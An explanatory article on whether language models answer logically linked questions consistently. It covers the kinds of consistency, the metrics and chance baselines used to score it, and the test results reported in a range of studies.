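# The consistency of language models across related questions

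## What does it mean for a language model to be consistent?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer the text it receives. Some questions are linked, meaning that the correct answer to one limits what the correct answer to another can be. A model is logically consistent when its answers to linked questions can all be true together.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no, giving the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When the researchers asked separately whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, the model again answered no, this time giving the reason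 that places on different continents have no meaningful north-south relation. One of the two places is further south, so one of the answers should have been yes. The researchers asked each question 200 times, and the model answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model starts each separate question from the prompt, which is the text the user supplies. Its answers to other questions have no effect unless the prompt includes them. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It can pick the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks a token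 other than the most probable one.

With sampling, a single reply is one draw from a distribution over possible answers. If the 200 runs are representative, a user who asks Gemini each river question once will get "no" both times about 62% of the time (0.99 × 0.63) and the correct pair of answers about 37% of the time.

Training does little to link a model's answers to related questions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the usual training objectives treat each input separately. Fine-tuning on example answers adds up the model's score on each example, and reinforcement learning averages a reward over individual replies. Neither objective has a term that compares two replies. They allow that consistency can still emerge if the model is flexible enough and the data cover enough cases. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic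 Constraints*, make a similar point about pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. A model may learn from a text that "alcohol" fits the end of "When driving, it is not safe to drink" without directly learning that "alcohol" is a bad ending when the "not" is removed.

### The kinds of consistency

Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys work from 2019 to 2025 and finds definitions that cover quite different behaviour and sometimes conflict. It sorts these definitions into formal (or logical) consistency, which follows rules that a tester can write down, and informal consistency, which covers everything else, such as keeping to the same moral values across situations.

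Much of the vocabulary for the formal group comes from *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022), a benchmark (a standard set of tests) that divides consistency into semantic, logical and factual types. Factual consistency means agreement with known facts or with a given document, so it is closer to accuracy than to a relation between answers. However, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists factuality as a type of logical consistency rather than as a separate category.

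Several kinds of consistency require a model to give the same answer every time. The simplest is agreement across repeated runs of one question. Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, repeatedly asked models questions such as "what is cryptography" and compared the replies. Bloom, an openly available model, passed trivially by returning identical text each time, so the test revealed nothing about it.

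A language model has paraphrase consistency if it gives the same answer to differently worded versions of one question. Jang and colleagues call this semantic consistency. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) ask whether it is true that cats are mammals, and then whether the statement "cats are mammals" is accurate. The correct answer to both is yes. The versions can also be in different languages, as in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026).

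Symmetry means that a model's answer about a pair of sentences should stay the same when their order is swapped. For example, whether two sentences mean the same thing does not depend on which comes first. Jang and colleagues gave 30 such questions to each of five people, who were inconsistent on only 0.7% of them. Symmetry does not apply to every relation, because "a dog is running" implies "an animal is running", but the reverse does not follow. A tester can swap the sentences only when the correct label stays the same, as it does when two sentences contradict each other.

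In other cases, a change in the question should bring a matching change in the answer. Pres and colleagues call this equivariance, a term borrowed from mathematics, and use invariance for cases where the answer should stay the same. Negation is the clearest example of equivariance. Gu and Chen tell a model that if it is raining the ground is wet, and that it is raining. The model should then answer yes to "Is the ground wet?" and no to "Is the ground not wet?" Whether negation should change the answer also depends on the task. Jang and colleagues give the example of a news sentence about the footballer Son Heung-min signing a new contract, whose topic is still sport when the sentence is negated.

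To be consistent under implication, a model that affirms one statement must also affirm whatever follows from it. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) cites the example that if X is a dog, X has a tail. Some dogs have no tail, so a tester has to be sure the rule holds before counting a violation as an error.

Transitivity combines such links, and BECEL tests it with word senses. If "bank" has the same meaning in sentences A and B, and in B and C, it must have the same meaning in A and C. If its meaning is the same in A and B but different in B and C, it must differ between A and C. If its meaning differs in both pairs, it may be the same or different in A and C.

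The remaining kind of consistency is between different tasks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures whether a model applies a concept in the same way when it generates an answer and when it later evaluates one. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) asked models for facts and then asked the same models to confirm them. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, then gave that same date as the correct one.

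Behavioural consistency means that a model behaves the same way across repeated runs, formats and tasks that should call for the same behaviour, although BECEL and the 2025 survey use the term for language model consistency as a whole. A model can be consistent across runs, formats or tasks without being consistent across all three. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) scored models working as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Llama-405B scored 0.348 across repeated attempts at the same task but only 0.071 overall, across different tasks.

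### The general rule

All these kinds share one form. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write it as:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A model follows a consistency rule on questions x₁ and x₂ if Q(f(x₁), f(x₂)) holds whenever P(x₁, x₂) holds. Here f(x) is the model's answer to question x, P is a relation between questions, and Q is a relation between answers. For paraphrase, P is "these questions mean the same" and Q is "these answers are the same". A model cannot break the rule on unrelated questions, because P does not hold between them. The rule is a fair test only if Q holds between the correct answers whenever P holds between the questions.

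Fluri and colleagues illustrate the rule with football. Let x₁ be the question of how likely Argentina is to win the 2026 World Cup, and x₂ the question of how likely it is to survive the group stage. Relation P is that a team must survive the group stage to win the tournament. Relation Q is that the probability given for x₂ must therefore be at least as high as the probability given for x₁.

Now suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the title (x₁) and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage (x₂). The probability of surviving and then losing would have to be minus 10%, which is impossible, so at least one forecast is wrong. It is unclear whether the first is too high, the second is too low, or both. A tester can detect the error without knowing either correct probability, which is why the researchers applied the rule to chess positions, forecasts and legal judgments.

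One failed check shows that a model is inconsistent, but passing any number of checks does not prove that it is consistent, since it may fail on the next pair of questions.

### How consistency relates to accuracy

A model whose answers are all correct is also consistent, because the correct answers satisfy Q. Inconsistent answers must therefore include at least one error. Patwardhan and colleagues state both of these points and add that consistency does not imply accuracy. For example, a model that had north and south reversed throughout would answer yes to the first river question and no to the second, and these answers would be consistent but both wrong. A model might also avoid contradiction by never committing itself to anything, which Pres and colleagues see as a danger of training for consistency alone.

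A model with high but imperfect accuracy can still be quite inconsistent, because consistency depends on which items it gets wrong as well as how many. Jang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that answers ten yes/no items, each in an original and a swapped version. The model gets eight of the ten right in each version, so its accuracy is 80% both times. But the two items it misses in the first version are different from the two it misses in the second. It therefore gives one right and one wrong answer on four items, which makes it inconsistent 40% of the time. If it had missed the same two items in both versions, its accuracy would still have been 80%, but its inconsistency would have been zero.

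Two wrong answers to open-ended questions can differ from each other. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* therefore sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is correct before testing whether a method has made a model more consistent. Otherwise, a gain in accuracy could be mistaken for a gain in consistency.

Some researchers require accuracy in their definition of consistency. Gu and Chen call a model's answers to five linked questions consistent only if all five are correct, so five wrong answers that don't contradict each other still count as a failure.

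### Real contradictions and apparent ones

Conflicting answers prove an error only if both questions mean what the tester thinks they mean. One possible defence, hinted at in Gemini's second reply, is that "south of" has no clear meaning for places on different continents. If so, answering no to both questions would be consistent, although Gemini's first reply did not use that reading.

To remove such cases, Arcuschin and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o judge first whether each question was clear, and then whether giving the same answer to a question and its reverse would be a contradiction. One of the researchers later checked a sample of the surviving pairs by hand and judged about 2% of them ambiguous.

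They also reran the experiment with "N/A" allowed as an answer. The share of pairs showing a systematic contradiction fell from 2.17% to 1.03% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 13.49% to 12.81% for GPT-4o-mini. So forcing a choice may explain some of Gemini's contradictions, but it explains few of GPT-4o-mini's.

Names with more than one meaning cause a similar problem. Sedova and colleagues tested language models on 49 of them, including Apple. A model can give Apple a founding year in one reply and a colour in another without contradicting itself, if the first reply is about the company and the second is about the fruit.

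*Beyond Correctness* (2026) sets strict criteria for a contradiction within a single response, and they apply equally well across separate responses. The two claims must be about the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, at the same time and using the same measurement convention. They must be impossible to hold together, and the model must not have withdrawn either claim or offered it only as an alternative.

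A question can have several correct answers. The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, if each number doubles, or with 7, if the gap between numbers grows by one each time. A model that answers 8 one time and 7 another has varied without making an error. It would contradict itself if it answered 7 and then explained that each number doubles. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) tested OpenAI models on ambiguous sequences and found average consistency between 67% and 82%. Even the models that usually gave one answer often assigned considerable probability to others.

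A change of context can also justify a change of answer. Pres and colleagues accept that a model may fit its reply to a user's stated values on questions where values differ. A factual answer should not change because the user has revealed a belief about it. The tester has to decide which differences between two prompts are relevant and build that decision into relation P. Novikova and colleagues add that users sometimes want variety, as in brainstorming.

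### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

Researchers use "self-consistency" both for a property of a model and for a method of answering. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which is more clearly called self-consistency decoding. The software samples many replies to one question, each with its own written reasoning, then takes the most common final answer and ignores the reasoning. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct lines of thought tend to agree on a final answer more than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

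Pres and colleagues, by contrast, use "self-consistency" to mean coherence between a model's answers to different inputs, and Sedova and colleagues use it to mean agreement with the model's earlier statements.

Self-consistency decoding does not make a model's answers consistent across questions. Taking the majority of Gemini's 200 replies to each river question gives "no" to both, which is a contradiction. Single draws would produce this contradiction about 62% of the time, but majority voting removes the variation between runs, so it appears every time.

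## How is consistency turned into a number?

A consistency test needs a set of linked questions, the rules that connect their answers, and a way of counting failures. The way of counting matters, because the same answers can score perfectly on one measure and fail another. Take four questions about bats:

1. Is a bat a mammal?
2. Do all mammals have a backbone?
3. Does a bat have a backbone?
4. Does a bat lack a backbone?

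Two rules connect them. Under the transitivity rule, a model that answers yes to questions 1 and 2 must also answer yes to question 3. Under the negation rule, questions 3 and 4 must get opposite answers. Here are the correct answers and those of three imaginary models:

| Question | Correct | Model A | Always-yes model | All-wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
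| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

The main measures rate these models as follows:

| Measure | Model A | Always-yes model | All-wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pairwise agreement | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Rules broken | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Every answer correct | no | no | no |
| All answers can be true together | no | no | yes |
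| Revision cost | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### The main measures

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of answers that are compatible. A set of n questions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five questions have ten. For paraphrases, two answers are compatible if they are the same. If a model answers yes to four wordings of a question and no to a fifth, six of the ten pairs match, so its pairwise agreement is 60%. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a version in which a second model judges whether each pair is compatible.

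A model can get a perfect score for pairwise agreement and still contradict itself. For example, it might answer that bats are mammals, that all mammals have a backbone, and that bats have no backbone. Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three cannot, so a measure that only compares pairs of answers misses the contradiction.

The violation rate is the share of cases in which a model breaks a given rule. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, define two versions for rules of the form "if L, then R":

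global violation rate = cases that break the rule ÷ all cases

conditional violation rate = cases that break the rule ÷ cases in which the model affirms L

A model that never affirms L cannot break the rule, which lowers its global rate. The conditional rate counts only the cases where the model affirms L. Li and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, which should not depend on the order of the sentences. BERT broke this rule on 18.6% of all pairs (the global rate), but on 60.3% of the pairs that it labelled a contradiction in at least one order (the conditional rate). *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) subtracts the conditional rate from 1 to get a consistency score.

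A set-level score is the share of question sets whose answers pass as a group, but researchers define passing differently. Gu and Chen require every answer to be correct. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) requires only that the answers can all be true together, which logicians call satisfiability. A model whose answers are all wrong but compatible with each other fails the first test and passes the second.

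Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, report both kinds of score for paraphrases. One is the share of questions a model gets right in every wording. The other is the share of questions whose answers get more than one label across wordings. For factual questions, the only labels are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

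To test satisfiability, Salla and colleagues give a model a list of premises, such as the rules for booking meeting rooms, and ask about five questions based on them. The model labels each statement "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown". Software then converts "entailed" into the statement itself and "contradicted" into its negation. A solver, which is a program that searches for a way to make a set of statements true, checks the whole combination:

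premises AND answer 1 AND answer 2 AND … AND answer n

Running the solver after every question shows where a contradiction first appears, which for Model A is question 3. Salla and colleagues call the share of questions at which a contradiction first appears the contradiction density. Here it is one in four. Further answers cannot remove a contradiction, so each set has at most one such question unless the earlier answers are revised.

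Revision cost is the smallest number of answers that must change to make the set consistent. Model A's revision cost is 1, because changing its answer to either question 1 or question 2 is enough. But both of those answers were right, so either change would make the model less accurate. Making all the answers correct would take two changes.

Kassner and colleagues use a weighted version, in which the penalty for changing an answer is larger if the model was more confident in it. Suppose Model A had a confidence of 0.9 in each of its first two answers and 0.4 in each of its last two. Changing one of the first two would add a penalty of 0.9, while changing both of the last two would add 0.8, so the solver would change the last two and arrive at the correct answers. The rules also have weights, so the solver can leave a low-weight rule broken if satisfying it would add too large a penalty.

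### What guessing would score

Random answers satisfy some rules most of the time. The chance rate of a rule is the number of answer patterns that satisfy it divided by the number of possible patterns, which is 2ⁿ for n yes/no questions.

| Rule | Patterns that satisfy it | Chance rate | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (same answer) | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Negation (opposite answers) | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
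| Implication | 3 of 4 | 3/4 | 0.415 bits |
| Transitivity | 7 of 8 | 7/8 | 0.193 bits |
| Both bat rules together | 7 of 16 | 7/16 | 1.193 bits |

A model breaks an implication only by answering yes to the "if" part and no to what follows. It breaks transitivity only by answering yes to the first two questions and no to the third. In the bat example, seven patterns of answers are possible for the first three questions, and each leaves only one consistent answer to the fourth.

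The last column comes from ModelLog, the framework that Richardson and colleagues published in September 2026. They define the informativeness of a rule as −log₂(chance rate). A rule worth 1 bit excludes half of all patterns, whereas transitivity excludes only an eighth. They also correct scores for chance:

corrected score = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A model that satisfies a rule 90% of the time gets a corrected score of 0.8 for negation, 0.6 for implication and 0.2 for transitivity. A raw score of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was tested.

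ModelLog applies this correction to a model's probabilities instead of its final answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation. If the two are treated as independent, the probability that exactly one of them is true is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The corrected score is (0.74 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.48.

Chance rates also depend on the form of the answers. Li and colleagues label each pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Three pairs can therefore be labelled in 27 ways, and 21 of these satisfy their transitivity rules, so the chance rate is 78%.

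*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) asks models which of two items ranks higher, for example which of two summaries is more coherent. The score is the share of item sets whose answers contain no cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. With three items, two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles, so a model answering at random would score 6/8. With five items, there are ten comparisons and 1,024 patterns, but only 120 contain no cycle, so the random score drops to about 12%.

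### What accuracy alone would produce

Most models do much better than guessing, so a more demanding baseline is the consistency that their accuracy alone would produce. This independence baseline assumes that a model's errors on different questions are independent. A model that is right 90% of the time would then get four out of four questions right with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

The true figure can range from 60%, if no two errors fall in the same set, to 90%, if the errors always fall together. Larger sets are harder, so scores from sets of different sizes are not comparable. At 95% accuracy, the baseline is 77% for sets of five questions and 46% for sets of fifteen.

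The baseline also depends on which set-level score the tester uses. On the bat questions, a model with 90% accuracy and independent errors avoids contradiction about 81% of the time and gets every answer right 66% of the time. Most of the difference comes from errors on questions 1 and 2, which don't cause a contradiction if the model answers questions 3 and 4 correctly.

A fair baseline uses the model's accuracy on every question in the set. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of Gu and Chen's original questions right. If all five questions in each set were equally easy and its errors were scattered at random, it would get every question right in 94.6% of sets. It did so in 60.3%, but it also did worse on some of the reworded questions, so scattered errors do not explain the whole gap.

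For two yes/no questions that should get the same answer, the baseline is:

expected agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Here a is the accuracy on each question. The first term is the probability that both answers are right, and the second is the probability that both are wrong. The formula also works for a question and its negation, because the two answers are opposites, as they should be, when both are right or both are wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use the general form p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) to compare the errors of people and image-recognition systems, whose accuracies p₁ and p₂ can differ.

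*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of a model with 95% accuracy, for which the expected agreement is 0.905. Expected agreement falls to 0.82 at 90% accuracy and 0.5 at 50%, then rises to 0.82 at 10%. A very inaccurate model's answers usually agree because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. For questions with more options, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. Under that assumption, expected agreement at 10% accuracy is only 0.28 for questions with four options.

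Agreement above the baseline does not prove that a model connects the two questions, because agreement also rises when some questions are harder than others. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) show this in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* They calculate agreement as the average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over all questions, where θ is a model's accuracy across all the wordings of one question. This average equals the baseline plus twice the variance of θ across questions.

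If a model is 80% accurate overall and every question is equally hard for it, its answers to two wordings of a question agree 68% of the time. If it always gets half of the questions right and gets the other half right 60% of the time, agreement rises to 76%. If it always gets the same 80% of the questions right and the rest wrong, agreement is 100%.

Geirhos and colleagues correct for the baseline with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for measuring agreement between raters:

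κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A model with 95% accuracy whose answers agree 95% of the time gets a κ of about 0.47. This correction is imperfect, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that κ is undefined when both accuracies are 100% and that its possible range depends on how much the accuracies differ. If a model is right on 90% of original questions and 70% of reworded ones, κ cannot exceed 0.41.

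### Models that favour one answer

A model that answers yes to every question passes every paraphrase test, even though its answers reflect no knowledge. It also passes every implication and transitivity test in which the required answer is yes. The conditional violation rate does not detect the problem, since the model affirms both the "if" part and the conclusion, but the model fails every negation test.

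A model that always answers no does equally well on paraphrases. It never says yes to the "if" part of a rule, so its global violation rate for implication and transitivity is zero and its conditional rate is undefined. It also fails every negation test.

Tests therefore need rules that sometimes require a change of answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) counts cases of "repetition under negation", where a model gives the same answer to a question and its negated form. Kassner and colleagues include rules such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish", which a model breaks by always answering yes.

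Kappa can also reveal the bias. Suppose half the statements in a negation test are true. The always-yes model is then right on half the original questions and half the negated ones, so its expected agreement is 0.5. But it gets only one question in every pair right, so its observed agreement is zero and κ is −1.

Real models have weaker biases of this kind. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, phrased either as neutral choices between two options or as yes/no questions. In English, the yes/no form increased negative answers by 31% to 203%. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

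Braun's results fit a tendency to reject statements better than a preference for the word "no" whatever it means, which is Braun's conclusion. Braun reasons that most of the models also seemed to use "no" more when asked whether they disagreed with a statement. But this compares "no" with the neutral option for rejecting the statement, although "no, I don't disagree" means accepting it. Compared with the neutral option for accepting, "no" became rarer for all five models (for GPT-4o it fell from 2,129 answers to 1,476).

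### What can distort a score

Researchers often use a language model to write paraphrases and negations, and some of these change the meaning of the question. Faghih and colleagues generated paraphrases with GPT-4.1-mini and discarded those that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and a separate model checked that the two versions implied each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs, with 92–98% agreement that the questions asked the same thing.

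Small error rates in paraphrases add up across a set. If 5% of paraphrases change the meaning, 23% of sets of five contain at least one that does, and a model that answers the faulty paraphrase correctly may appear inconsistent. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), experts discussed each sentence pattern and dropped those they could not agree on. Negated questions can be unclear even when grammatical. Braun notes that "yes" in reply to "don't you agree?" does not always signal agreement.

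Random sampling alone can make a model's answers disagree. If a model has an 80% chance of answering yes to each of two paraphrases, one sampled answer to each will disagree 32% of the time, even though the wording has no effect. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature may inflate inconsistency by making a model produce words that would normally be unlikely. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) found that models were much more consistent with greedy decoding than with sampling from the most likely tokens, although sampling gave more accurate answers.

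Greedy decoding has the opposite weakness, because it turns tiny differences in probability into opposite answers. If the probability of yes is 51% for one wording and 49% for another, the answer flips. Comparing the disagreement between wordings with the disagreement between repeated runs of one wording helps to separate the effect of wording from random variation.

The software that reads the answers can also make mistakes. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested models with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format. When they scored Gemma-2 by the probability it gave to each option, its accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when another model judged whether the written replies were correct. The researchers conclude that much of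 the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring.

Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, so the results do not show that individual answers are stable. When people graded the replies, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions.

Long replies are harder to compare. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements from 2,976 people and found that automatic measures usually did not match those judgements well.

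Abstaining can raise a consistency score without any gain in knowledge. In the test by Salla and colleagues, "unknown" adds no statement for the solver to check, so a model that always answers "unknown" is perfectly consistent and has a revision cost of zero. They therefore checked whether "unknown" became more common when their method improved consistency, and found that its share stayed between 16% and 19%.

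The same problem affects their conversion of answers into logic, which was wrong in 5–9% of the cases they checked by hand. The system treated these failures as "unknown", which could hide real contradictions. In Gu and Chen's score, by contrast, a wrong "cannot be determined" makes the whole set fail.

A model can use earlier answers in its prompt to keep later ones consistent. Kassner and colleagues deliberately include such answers. Their model said yes when asked whether swallows have gills, but no when the prompt included its earlier answer that swallows are not fish. Salla and colleagues warn that showing a model its earlier answers can also spread an early mistake to later ones. Braun sent every question as a separate request to prevent such effects. Separate requests test whether a model's answers agree without reminders, while a shared conversation also tests how well it uses its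 earlier answers.

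## Do models contradict themselves on logically linked questions?

Language models contradict themselves on logically linked questions. Tests have found inconsistent answers in about 3% to more than 70% of cases, depending on the model and the logical rule tested.

### Early tests, 2020 to 2024

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, published in 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze asked BERT and similar models to complete sentences such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". The models often completed both with the same word, such as "fly". A year later, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* found that such models also tended to change their answers when a question was reworded. BeliefBank, from the same year, linked thousands of statements about animals and plants with logical rules, so researchers could check many answers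 for contradictions at once. Recent models do much better on such tests. In *LogiConBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast score above 95% on BeliefBank and several similar tests.

A model may contradict itself because it learned a fact in only one direction. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the "reversal curse" in a 2023 paper of that title. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could not answer. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B after A, which does not by itself make A more likely after B.

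Models can usually reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, but they have trouble reversing facts they must recall from training. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on synthetic biographies and found that a model could identify a person from a detail only if some of its training text put the detail before the name. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues reduced the problem by also training on text with the word order reversed.

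The reversal curse leads more directly to gaps in knowledge than to contradictions. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but answers "I don't know" when asked who her son is has not contradicted itself, though it may do so if it guesses another name.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring, Evaluating and Improving Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, cited this trouble with inverse relations when they tested how models handle reversed comparisons. They asked ten models which of two summaries was more coherent, which of two documents was more relevant, and which of two events came first. On the summaries, Mistral-7B ranked 95.1% of five-item sets without a cycle, compared with about 12% for random answers. But it chose the same summary after the order was swapped only 59.9% of the time, and it gave the opposite answer to the negated question only 51.2% of the time, when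 guessing would give 50% on both.

A preference for one position could produce this pattern. If a model always chooses the summary that comes first in the prompt, its choices will form a perfect ranking when the researchers list every pair in the same order, but they will all flip when that order is reversed. A model's transitivity also did not predict its agreement with human judges, as the correlation between the two was below 0.05 on all three tasks.

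### Tests of single rules

Richardson and colleagues tested 12 base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions. Their test suite, PROBCT, uses a model's next-word probabilities instead of its written answers. A word that fits can still have a low probability because many other words fit too, so the researchers scale the probabilities up according to the number of plausible alternatives. For example, SmolLM2-135M, a small model, gives "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", which the adjustment raises to 0.58. After "A computer is an", the adjusted probability is 0.001.

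The score is the share of examples in which the adjusted probabilities satisfy a rule better than chance:

| Rule | Example | Range across 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | A golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, so a golden retriever is a mammal | 35–81% |
| Implication | If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 45–83% |
| Exclusive categories | A golden retriever is a mammal or a reptile, not both | 49–68% |
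| Exclusive places | Paris is in France or Germany, not both | 9–32% |
| Negation | A word should fit a statement or its negation, not both | 16–23% |

The low scores for negation result partly from how the score is calculated. A model beats chance only if it gives the word a probability above 0.5 in either the statement or its negation, and below 0.5 in the other. A model that gives the word a low probability in both sentences fails, even if the probabilities differ in the right direction. The same model would easily pass an implication test, because it would not affirm the "if" part. Low probabilities could therefore explain some of the difference in scores between rules.

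Larger models often did worse on transitivity and implication. The smallest Gemma-3 model satisfied transitivity better than chance in 81% of examples, and the largest in 40%. On implications, the smallest model's probability for the broad conclusion ("mammal") was on average 0.17 higher than for the specific premise ("dog"), while the largest model's was 0.24 lower. Someone writing about a golden retriever is more likely to call it a dog than a mammal, so the larger models may score worse because they are better at predicting what people write. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

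Models also make mistakes with negation in written answers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* uses about 105,000 examples that pair a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with a negated version, "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer to the negated version. After answering the original question correctly, eight models repeated that answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

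The models were more likely to repeat an answer if they were more confident in it, even though knowing the capital well should make it easier to avoid. To find out why, the researchers traced the effect of "not" through the internal computations of several models, mainly Gemma 3-12B. The word weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". If "Madrid" starts with enough support, the model still gives it as the answer. Removing the internal signal that "not" produces brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases where the model had changed it.

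This failure has a different cause from the reversal curse, since the model has learned the relevant fact but fails to exclude it as an answer. However, people rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model might treat "not" as a typo. The researchers removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but that does not rule out this explanation.

Gu and Chen used yes/no questions and found that the position and number of negations matter more than wording. One of their tests replaces a rule with its contrapositive. "If it is raining, the ground is wet" is logically equivalent to "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", so the answer to any question based on the rule should stay the same. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original and the contrapositive version correctly in only 72.4% of cases, compared with 84.6% for double negation and 98.7% for a change to the passive voice. The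 model got almost all the original questions right, so it had the knowledge needed for the other versions.

Models sometimes appear to be reasoning when they are just favoring "yes" or "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 questions with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". One prompt states that Savir is probably going to be at a party. The correct answer is "yes" when the prompt asks whether it is true that he might be there, and "no" when it asks whether that is *false*.

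Other questions offer a conclusion that does not follow. For example, even if two people will each probably come to a party, it may be unlikely that both will. If each has an independent 60% chance of coming, the chance that both come is 36%.

Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no, and used the lower of the two as its score. A model that always answers yes scores zero, because it gets every question in the second group wrong. Only 9 of the 29 models beat random guessing. Most favoured one answer regardless of the logic, with some favouring yes and others no. This bias leads to contradictions because a model tends to give the same answer to a question and its negation.

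Accuracy also differed by up to 64 percentage points depending on whether a question used a negative adjective ("Is it incorrect that...?") or the word "not" ("Is it not correct that...?"). Part of this difference may arise because, as Hasan and colleagues point out, a question that begins "Is it not..." can sound like an invitation to agree in ordinary usage.

### Tests of whole sets

*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tests models by asking about each premise in a separate prompt, then about a conclusion that the premises together imply. Its benchmark, ECF-Bench, has 3,200 such sets of questions, with answers verified by a solver. Seven models affirmed the premises but denied the conclusion in 17% to 58% of cases, depending on the length and structure of the argument. Repeating the premises in the final prompt and sampling several answers cut GPT-4's rate from 18.7%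 to 9.1%. Some of the contradictions therefore arise because a model does not recall the premises when it answers the final question, not because it cannot draw the conclusion.

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tests 18 models on ConsistencyBench, which has 1,904 questions in 493 sets and covers six kinds of formal and everyday reasoning. GPT-4.1 did best. It got 83.0% of questions right, but its set-level score was only 46.7%.

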